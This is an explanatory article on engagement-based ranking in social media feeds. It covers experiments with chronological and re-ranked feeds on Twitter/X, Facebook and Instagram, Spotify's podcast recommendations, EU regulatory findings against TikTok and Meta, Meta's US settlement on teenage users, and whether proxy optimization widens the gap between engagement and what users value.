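The last row concerns satisfaction. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked timeline, so for politics, stated preferences differed from revealed ones. Participants probably liked the ranked non-political tweets better, since they preferred the ranked tweets overall. They also reported feeling a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

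Participants may have misread tweet authors' emotions, especially those of their opponents, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and rating tweets one at a time is unlike scrolling past them. The chronological timeline also wasn't free of the ranking's influence. People follow accounts they found through the ranking, and the people running those accounts may have learned to post what it promotes, so the audit could understate the ranking's long-run effect.

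### Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

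The simulated timeline also contained fewer tweets from the other side, which accounts for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility fell mainly because participants had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before, and people's feelings about the two sides showed no statistically significant improvement over those produced by Twitter's timeline. A feed can therefore match users' preferences more closely without doing more for society's goals, because some people prefer not to hear from their opponents.

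The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from the other side to promote. The three-point scale also produced many ties, which the simulation broke at random. The researchers then combined stated preference with a quality signal by breaking ties in favor of tweets less hostile towards the other side. Hostile tweets became much less prominent, and the share of tweets from the reader's own side didn't rise.

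X has since replaced the ranking system that this audit measured. In April 2023, the system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. The code X released in 2026 predicts the fifteen actions described earlier, none of which is a survey answer. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a project that reorders people's X feeds by basic human values, says the feed "predominantly optimizes for engagement signals". X still ranks posts by predicted engagement, but the weights, the model and the people posting have changed, so the audit's figures may no longer apply.

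### Chronological feeds

Several companies have kept some users on a feed sorted mainly by time and compared them with everyone else. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one large experiment of this kind, conducted with Meta during the 2020 American election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess teaches. Cunningham and colleagues list its results beside those of two company experiments.

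| Experiment | Effect of the chronological feed on use | Effect on low-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time down 3% after ten days and still falling | Not given |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time down 20% over three months | Share from untrustworthy sources up 70% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time down 10% over three months | Share from untrustworthy sources up 20% |
| Twitter holdout, begun in 2016 | About 38% fewer tweets seen per day | Rate of "marginally abusive" tweets up 8% |

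The second column is strong evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform. Companies at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had seen similar losses last for months or years.

The chronological feeds in the third column had a larger share of bad content, which seems to contradict the audit, but a larger share doesn't always mean more exposure. If Twitter's held-out users saw 38% fewer tweets, and the abusive share was 8% larger, they saw about a third fewer abusive tweets in total. On Facebook, the increase in untrustworthy content was too large to be offset by the drop in time spent. The chronological feed there also had less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends, so whether it was better depends on the standard of quality.

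A chronological feed is a poor test of engagement ranking because the normal feed's ranking also includes quality terms, and switching to chronological order removes both the engagement and quality terms at once. The figures in this hypothetical example are the share of a feed that comes from untrustworthy sources.

| | Without quality terms | With quality terms |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 4% | 2% |
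| By predicted engagement | 6% | 3% |

Ranking by engagement raises the share from untrustworthy sources by half in either column. The normal feed (3%) still has a lower share than a plain chronological one (4%), but only because the algorithm's quality terms outweigh the harm done by its engagement terms. Comparing those two feeds therefore measures the algorithm as a whole. To isolate the effect of engagement, a platform would have to lower the weights on predicted clicks and comments and leave everything else alone, as Facebook did when it tested lowering downstream MSI for civic and health posts.

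In practice, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking. Sorting by time gives more space to whoever posts most often, and it usually removes recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Many companies' "chronological" feeds also keep some quality filters and variety rules. Twitter's ranked timeline never ranked posts purely by engagement either, so the audit found extra anger despite whatever quality terms Twitter was using.

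Facebook's emergency measures make the 2020 result even harder to interpret. The temporary boost to publishers' quality scores, described earlier, came in the middle of the experiment. Critics have argued that such measures left the normal feed with unusually few untrustworthy sources, so the experiment exaggerated how well Facebook's ordinary ranking kept them out. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds people had that autumn, but it can't show how the chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's ranking in a normal year. Outside researchers may not learn of such changes while their study is running.

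### Better predictions at Spotify

In 2019, Spotify ran a two-week trial to test a single part of a recommender, the accuracy of its predictions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses the trial, which included 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts to try. For one group, Spotify chose the podcasts most popular with people of the same age, gender and country. For the other, it used a neural network to choose podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. Spotify designed both methods only to increase podcast listening.

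The personalized row produced 28.9% more streams, mostly because more people tried a podcast at all. Among those who did, listening was less varied. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly a person's streams are spread across categories such as comedy and true crime:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Each s is one category's share of the person's streams. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their streams equally between two categories scores about 0.69. The average score was 11.5% lower in the personalized group.

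That figure doesn't show that personalization narrowed anyone's tastes. Suppose 100 listeners each divide their streams equally between two categories, and better recommendations persuade another 13 people to try one comedy podcast each. The newcomers score 0 for diversity, so the average falls by 11.5% even though none of the original 100 changed their habits. Holtz and colleagues therefore call this result non-causal. They also found that variety across all listeners rose by 6%, as listeners became less like one another.

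Nobody asked the listeners whether they enjoyed the podcasts. Other research at Spotify had found that people with varied listening were less likely to leave, so narrower listening could eventually lead more subscribers to cancel. But this finding was a correlation, and curious people may simply be more loyal customers.

### Effects on political attitudes

The chronological feeds of 2020 changed what people saw but had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months. A companion experiment from the same election, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and also found no effect on attitudes. The paper's partial explanation is that the average user saw relatively little of this material to begin with.

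Another explanation is that turning an algorithm off doesn't undo what it has already done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid almost 5,000 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others. The effects below are in standard deviations.

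| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarization, the tendency to like one's own party and dislike the other, didn't change in either direction, but opinions on particular issues did change when users switched to the algorithmic feed. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

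Browser records suggest how this happened. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they returned to a chronological feed. The algorithm can therefore keep influencing what people see after they leave it, which could be why Guess and colleagues found no change.

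This account is plausible but unproven. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The experiment also tested X's algorithm as a whole. If the company favoured conservative posts for reasons unrelated to engagement, the shift in opinion wouldn't be evidence about engagement ranking.

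Researchers can avoid that problem by changing the position of one kind of post and leaving the rest of the feed alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model before displaying it. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The system moved posts with at least four of these features down in one group's feed and added more of them to another group's feed. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

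After a week of changed feeds in the summer of 2024, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Most of the 1,256 participants noticed no change in their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. It is also odd that the two effects are similar in size, because the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the second saw only 23% more.

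The experiment leaves it unclear whether engagement ranking favours hostility in particular. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Engagement ranking might therefore spread hostile political posts mainly because it favours political posts in general. In the Twitter audit, however, the ranked political tweets were much angrier than the newest ones, which suggests that ranking does favour hostility. The results may differ partly because X had already ranked the posts in the experiment's feeds, which can hide a relationship between hostility and engagement.

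A much longer test followed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants got either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives, three of them winners of a competition among researchers:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
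- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

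Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the largest effects, at just over 0.04 standard deviations each. Participants' support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly.

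The polarization result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would appear to. But all five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for an isolated finding.

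Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and gave creators no reason to change. Creators might write more constructively, but they might also learn which phrases the classifier scores as compassionate and add them to the same attacks.

### What people thought of the altered feeds

Participants with altered feeds reported worse recent experiences on the platforms than the control group, scoring 0.038 standard deviations lower in surveys. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* did worst, at −0.068 and −0.064. These alternatives put unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, sometimes in place of posts they might have wanted. Bad news and challenges to one's beliefs can also be unpleasant to read.

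*Add News* produced the biggest drop in both polarization and users' ratings. A company that judged it by user satisfaction would reject it, but might keep it if the goal were to reduce social division. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization without a significant drop in users' ratings.

People with altered feeds spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If X's ranking had already maximized these users' desktop time, an outsider's rule designed for another purpose shouldn't have increased it. X may have been optimizing for something else, such as replies or return visits, or its predictions may have been poor. Participants could also have shifted time from their phones, where their feeds hadn't changed. In any case, a less divisive ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

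Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but their experiment could have detected only large changes. People who saw more hostile posts reposted about twice as often as the control group, 1.07% of the time compared with 0.52%, and even that difference wasn't significant.

### Emotions and well-being

Changing a feed can change how people feel while they read it. Besides asking about the other party, Piccardi and colleagues placed short questions about emotions in the feed itself. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower, and people who saw more hostile posts reported similar increases. Neither group felt calmer or more excited than its control group. When the researchers later asked about the whole week, the differences in anger and sadness were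 no longer significant.

The longer experiments found no effect on well-being, either from several months of altered feeds (Stray and colleagues) or from switching X's algorithm on or off (Gauthier and colleagues). These results don't rule out a small effect. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on lowered well-being by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Leaving Facebook altogether for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, and reordering its posts would probably do less.

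## Changes to ranking required by courts and regulators

Those experiments changed feeds only for the length of the studies. Courts and regulators can require permanent changes, and in 2026 they began to press for them. They can change what the main feed optimizes by making a platform rank by different signals. They can also leave the main feed's goal unchanged and require a second feed that ignores personal data, or limit when and for how long people use the app.

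### Viewing time on TikTok

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Act doesn't prescribe ranking formulas, so the European Commission has to argue that a company's ranking creates a risk the company failed to assess or reduce.

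The European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole", in which the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the Commission believes that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' express choices to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere.

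A hypothetical example shows what removing viewing time would do. As in the earlier TikTok example, a like adds 10 points and a second of viewing adds 1, but pressing "not interested" subtracts 50, and comments and plays are left out. Anna often presses "not interested" on weight-loss videos but watches them anyway, while Bea likes them.

| | P(like) | P("not interested") | Expected seconds | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
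|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video, for Anna | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25 | 20.5 | −4.5 |
| Weight-loss video, for Bea | 0.30 | 0.005 | 25 | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| Music clip, for either | 0.08 | 0.01 | 12 | 12.3 | 0.3 |

When the score includes viewing time, TikTok shows Anna the weight-loss video first, no matter how often she objects to such videos. TikTok could show her the music first by removing viewing time from the score, or by keeping it and raising the button's penalty above 141 points.

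Neither change helps Bea, who explicitly prefers the videos the Commission is worried about. To protect her, TikTok would need a quality signal or a limit on how often similar videos appear. It already has measures to vary its recommendations, but the Commission considers them too weak.

### What could replace viewing time

TikTok would lose most of its data about users' tastes if it stopped using viewing time, because people press "like" and "not interested" much less often. It could train models to predict these rarer responses for everyone, or use surveys, as YouTube and Facebook do. New users would be harder to serve because they would have expressed almost no preferences. They might have to choose some topics or start with popular videos.

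The Commission would also have to define what counts as using viewing time. A platform could drop viewing time from the value function but still use a person's viewing history to predict what they will like. If people who watch many weight-loss videos also tend to like them, Anna's long views would still bring her more of those videos. A strict ban would have to cover the data used to make the predictions, as well as close substitutes for viewing time, such as whether someone finished or replayed a video.

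Testing the results would avoid some of these problems. A regulator could use test accounts to press "not interested" on a topic and count how often the topic comes back. TikTok could then choose its own formula, as long as the button worked.

### What "preliminary" means

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation and doesn't require TikTok to change anything. The company can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

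A company can also end a case by making binding commitments. TikTok did this in December 2025 to end a case about advertising transparency, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026). The Commission has now accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, according to the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026).

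TikTok rejects the November finding, saying that the Commission made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) had already objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission said TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the 1.4% reduction TikTok measured in its own test. It suggested introducing effective breaks, gradually disabling infinite scroll and adapting the recommender, but didn't say which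 signals should change. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Stokel-Walker for *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

Meta's position is similar. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (10 July 2026), the European Commission asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". That phrase is much vaguer than a ban on ranking by viewing time, and a company could claim to have complied by slightly lowering the weight it gives comments. This finding is also preliminary, and Meta disputes it. The case remained open after Meta settled a separate EU investigation by promising to simplify the reporting of illegal content, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting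 of illegal content*.

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can require so much. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Meta finding contestable and the decision easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The law firm Slaughter and May asks what the Commission must prove before it can force a redesign that might destroy much of a platform's value to creators and advertisers. The deactivation trial doesn't settle this, because its small average effects could hide serious harm to a few people in rabbit holes.

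### A feed without personalization

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms such as TikTok to offer a feed that isn't personalized. In August 2023, TikTok announced one that would combine videos popular in the user's area with videos from accounts the user follows, according to Tubefilter. Világgazdaság, citing Politico, reports that a Commission official said only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalized feed.

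That is one user in 500, but the other 499 don't necessarily prefer personalization. Few people on most platforms change their ranking settings, and the alternative may be unattractive, since someone who follows few accounts gets mostly content that is popular locally. But on X, roughly a quarter of the participants in the 2023 feed experiment had been using the chronological feed beforehand. They were paid volunteers on a service built around following people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that uptake depends partly on what the alternative offers.

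TikTok's alternative also depends on engagement, because a video becomes popular when many people watch it. It counts everyone's behaviour instead of predicting one person's. Anna could still see a weight-loss video that is popular locally, but the feed would no longer keep showing her such videos because of a prediction about her.

### The Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement

American courts have so far had more effect on Meta than the Commission has. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury in Kaley's case awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the fault to Meta and 30% to YouTube. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, leaving the companies to pursue their appeals. TikTok had settled before the trial.

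The verdict didn't order any change to ranking, and $6 million is a trivial sum for these companies. But many other people and school districts are suing, and 2,000 awards of that size would cost $12 billion.

Another trial began in Oakland in August, in a case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Less than ten days later, on 26 August, Meta reached a settlement with 52 attorneys general from American states, territories and the District of Columbia. A judge approved it the next day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't cover the claims of individuals or school districts.

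Reports differ on the size of the payment. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion over ten years, of which the company will pay about $12.7 billion regardless and $5.3 billion only if its rivals accept similar terms. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) gives a guaranteed $12 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion, while TechCentral.ie gives a total of nearly $16.7 billion. The largest difference is between the guaranteed sum and the full total. The other differences may come from what each account counts, since the guaranteed share is about 70% in both Meta's figures and Bansal and Hendrix's.

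Meta also expected to record an expense of about $10 billion. If it pays the $12.7 billion in ten equal annual instalments, the payments are worth about $9.8 billion today at an interest rate of 5%, which may explain the lower figure. Each instalment would be about a tenth of the largest fine the EU could impose, which TechCentral.ie puts at more than $13 billion.

The settlement's main protections apply automatically to users under 18:

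- Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and need a parent's permission to turn the limit off.
- Meta blocks both apps from midnight to 6 a.m.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalize. Meta must remind them of this option periodically, and parents can require it.

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Most of the terms last ten years.

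### What a time limit changes

A daily time limit reduces use without changing how the apps rank videos. Suppose five teenagers use the apps for 20, 40, 60, 150 and 230 minutes a day. A two-hour limit would cut their total from 500 minutes to 360 (28%), but all of the reduction would come from the two heaviest users.

The limit changes Meta's incentives a little. Once a teenager regularly reaches two hours, a more engaging feed can't add any minutes. But Meta still gains from making the feed more engaging for the three lighter users until they reach the limit too.

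The limit also addresses heavy use, not compulsive use, so it does nothing for a boy who keeps trying to stop after ten minutes but stays for 50. Meta must also show prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, which might help him more. TikTok's experience with prompts isn't encouraging, though Meta's will be more frequent.

Teenagers may also switch to another app, as adults did when researchers paid them to leave Instagram. Meta makes this argument too, though it has a commercial reason to want its competitors restricted. Meta says the conditional $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and making matching payments. Bansal and Hendrix also count Snap among the rivals and say Meta would then have to tighten its own limit. In the example, a one-hour limit would cut total use by 52%.

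Critics point out that the settlement leaves much of the recommender unchanged. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified at the Oakland trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that it "addresses but does not solve very significant problems". Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that the settlement relies on parents instead of dealing with default algorithms designed to keep children on the apps. Jennifer King of Stanford noted that it doesn't address infinite scroll.

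An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can examine raw data, systems and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen, who wrote the 2019 Facebook report on copied posts, expects that the states will have to keep the audits confidential. If so, parents couldn't see how often teenagers turn the limit off or choose the other feed.

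### Ranking as speech

California has gone further by restricting the default feed for minors. A law passed in 2024 requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed", which it defines as one that selects posts using information about the user. The law exempts posts the user expressly asked for, such as those from accounts they follow. Like the Commission's proposal for TikTok, it treats requests differently from interests inferred from behaviour.

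NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. The companies compare ranking posts to a newspaper editor's choice of what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court largely accepted that comparison for feeds that apply a platform's own standards, but did not decide whether it applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. By that reasoning, YouTube's demotion of borderline videos looks more like editing than its use of watch time does, and a company that ranks purely by engagement may have the weakest claim to protection.

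In September 2025, a federal appeals court left California's feed restriction in place, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. The court blocked a separate rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed separate lawsuits in November.

Meta has since agreed to hide like counts from teenagers in its settlement. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking a court to approve such changes, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. Her claim is too strong, because a company can agree to terms in a settlement that a state couldn't constitutionally impose on it.

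Allies of President Trump in Congress have raised a political version of the same objection, calling the Commission's actions a pretext for curbing political speech, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU tells TikTok to change addictive design* (2026). The objection is weak against removing viewing time from ranking, since the same rule would apply to a campaign speech and a cooking video. It would be stronger if the Commission told TikTok to show fewer videos about sadness, because regulators would then be choosing subjects, and TikTok might hide videos by people describing how they recovered.

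## Does the gap grow as optimization gets stronger?

Regulators who want platforms to rely less on viewing time assume that ranking harder by such signals makes feeds worse for users. The general version of this claim is that a proxy departs further from its target the more strongly a system optimizes it. The history of feeds supports that claim only if four things are true:

1. Recommenders have become stronger optimizers.
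2. The gap between engagement and what users value has grown.
3. Stronger optimization caused the growth.
4. New metrics moved the gap without closing it.

There is far more evidence that recommenders got stronger than that users ended up worse off.

### How recommenders got stronger

YouTube's early suggestions were based on what other viewers of the same video had watched. This was a simple form of collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the behaviour of similar people. By 2016 YouTube was using deep neural networks, which combined many more kinds of information. Later networks also used much more of each person's history. *TWIN* (2023) describes how Kuaishou extended its most detailed analysis of a user's history from about 100 actions to between 10,000 and 100,000.

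Reinforcement learning let a recommender aim beyond the next click. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, describe a system developed at the online retailer JD.com. After each recommendation, the system earns

reward = w₁ × clicks + w₂ × items scrolled through + w₃ × β / (time between visits)

where β is a constant. If a customer comes back after one day instead of two, the last term doubles. The system recommends whichever item has the highest expected total of present and future rewards. Zou and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and shopping records.

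Companies have since begun to use generative recommenders. Older systems score a list of candidates in several stages, while a generative recommender generates the code of a video it expects the user to want, much as a language model generates the next word. In an early test in July 2023, Kuaishou replaced one of its methods for finding candidates and raised watch time by 0.017%, according to *RecGPT* (2024). Kuaishou then built OneRec, which does the work of all the stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says OneRec uses ten times as much computation as the old ranking model, costs about a tenth as much to run as the old pipeline, and handles a quarter of the app's requests. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) followed two months later, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a test of a further version in Brazil.

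Each row of the table compares a new system with its predecessor in a test of about a week.

| Source | App | Time in the app | Retention over seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou | +0.54% | +0.05% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou Lite | +1.24% | +0.08% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Kuaishou | +0.47% | +0.07% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Kuaishou Lite | +0.74% | +0.03% |
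| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil | +0.37% | +0.19% |

Other companies and teams report gains too. *GEMs* (2026) reports a 0.17% increase in time spent on Kuaishou Lite, and the *TransX Technical Report* (2026) reports a click rate 6% higher than an earlier generative model's, with gains that lasted through a five-week holdout.

Companies rarely publish their failed models, but recommenders almost certainly search harder and predict better than they used to. The gains in time spent are small, though. If the improvements from the two OneRec systems compounded, people would spend about 1% more time on Kuaishou and 2% more on Kuaishou Lite. That is valuable to a company with 400 million daily users, which counts a 0.1% increase in watch time as a success. But it also means a system can search much harder while the proxy barely rises. If harm to users depends on how much extra engagement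 the system gets out of them, ten times the computation may do them little additional harm.

### Posts with the highest reach

The best-known evidence that the gap grows compares posts rather than successive generations of recommenders. In the Facebook surveys described earlier, users rated the posts with the highest reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, "bad for the world" more often than average posts. Roose and colleagues report that this alarmed some employees.

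The finding resembles a dose-response test. If patients who take more of a drug have more side effects, the drug is more likely to be the cause. Here the dose is reach, because the posts at the top are the ones the ranking favoured most. The pattern is also worse than a widening gap alone, because the top posts were worse than the average ones. In the earlier example of picking the best of a larger pool, the gap could widen while every pick got better.

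However, Facebook didn't assign reach at random, and posts with high reach differ from others in many ways. Suppose users call 15% of posts from public pages and 5% of posts from friends bad for the world, regardless of reach. If public pages supply 20% of all posts and 90% of the top 1% by reach, users will call 7% of all posts bad and 14% of the top ones. The rate would double because posts from friends usually have smaller potential audiences, even if engagement ranking had no effect on quality.

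The comparison also used a single ranking system, so it can't show what happens as a system gets stronger. Its questions were about the world, so the answers are evidence of how users see society's target, not of what they enjoy, since someone can enjoy a post and still think it does harm.

The problem existed before the switch to MSI and long before generative recommenders. Cunningham and colleagues cite a BuzzFeed analysis in which half of the most-engaged-with Facebook posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation.

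### Facebook's most-viewed lists

Each quarter since 2021, Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* has listed the 20 posts and 20 links that reached the most people in American feeds. Jeff Allen, who wrote the 2019 internal report on copied posts, later left Facebook and co-founded the Integrity Institute, which analyses these lists. He fails an item if a reader cannot find out who is responsible for it, if the account copied its material, if a network of near-identical pages spread it, or if it broke Facebook's rules.

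In *The Integrity Institute’s Analysis of Facebook’s Widely Viewed Content Report*, Allen (2022) found that the share of top items that failed rose from 65% to 85% during 2021. Cunningham and colleagues put the share at 60% to 80% for 2021 and 2022.

The rise is weak support for the argument, because it amounts to eight more items out of 40 and Allen has a simpler explanation for much of it. Earlier in the year, Facebook was boosting links from health authorities such as UNICEF, which pass the checks easily. By the last quarter it had apparently stopped, and was adding Instagram Reels to people's feeds instead. Many of these short videos came from anonymous accounts, whose share of the top items rose from 5% to 45%. On this explanation, much of the rise came from a change in what Facebook promoted rather than from stronger optimization of the same measure.

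The lists are also sensitive to individual spammers. Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* reports that 17.5% of that quarter's top items broke Facebook's policies. The violations almost disappeared in the next quarter. Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3* traces nearly all of the past year's inauthentic activity to one network of groups, which Facebook seemed to have cleaned up.

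The checks also don't measure what readers got out of a post. A stolen joke fails them, though readers might still find it funny. Ten of the 20 most-viewed links that quarter came from the publisher Insider. None of the ten contained original reporting, but Allen counted them as original because Insider had written its own summaries of other people's interviews and videos.

### Changes over time

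A long series of answers to the same survey question would be a better test. Facebook and Instagram repeatedly asked users whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Cunningham and colleagues describe this survey but give no year-by-year results. Facebook's general satisfaction measures were less promising, and an internal document from 2020 described them as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

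Even a precise series of satisfaction measurements could mislead, because unhappy users leave. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and 20 of the other 30 quit, satisfaction rises from 70% to 87.5% although nobody likes the service any better.

Zhan found that Kuaishou's recommendations shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months in which the platform was trying to increase watch time. Duration bias, the known fault in using watch time as a proxy, would produce such a shift as optimization continued. But the platform withheld the absolute numbers, and creators may have uploaded more long videos or viewers may have come to prefer them. The shift also doesn't show that viewers were worse off.

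### Other causes

Even if feeds did get worse, optimization is only one possible reason.

User growth can widen the gap. A larger audience includes more people who will dislike any given post, and more people posting means more spam. This cause is hard to separate from optimization, because a larger pool of candidate posts makes selection stronger even if nobody changes the ranking.

Many of the complaints concern politics, which became more hostile in several countries for reasons that predate the ranking changes. For example, one Polish party had already turned negative after losing power in 2015.

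Allen describes a link in Facebook's top 20 that showed most visitors a plain picture gallery but sent those arriving from Facebook to a version with perhaps 40 advertisements. At a typical rate of $5 per thousand advertisements, each of those visitors would be worth about 20 cents. Anyone who can earn that much has a reason to seek traffic under any ranking, although which tricks work depends on the ranking.

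Leaks, lawsuits and new research teams brought more problems to light after 2016. Bad news can also change opinions faster than a feed can get worse. Roose and colleagues reported that about half of Facebook's employees thought the company had a positive impact on the world in November 2020, down from roughly three quarters earlier that year.

Experiments can rule out causes such as elections and the advertising market, because all participants are exposed to the same ones. But the Twitter audit, which found angrier tweets in the ranked feed, compared ranking with no ranking, so it doesn't show what a stronger version of the same ranking would do.

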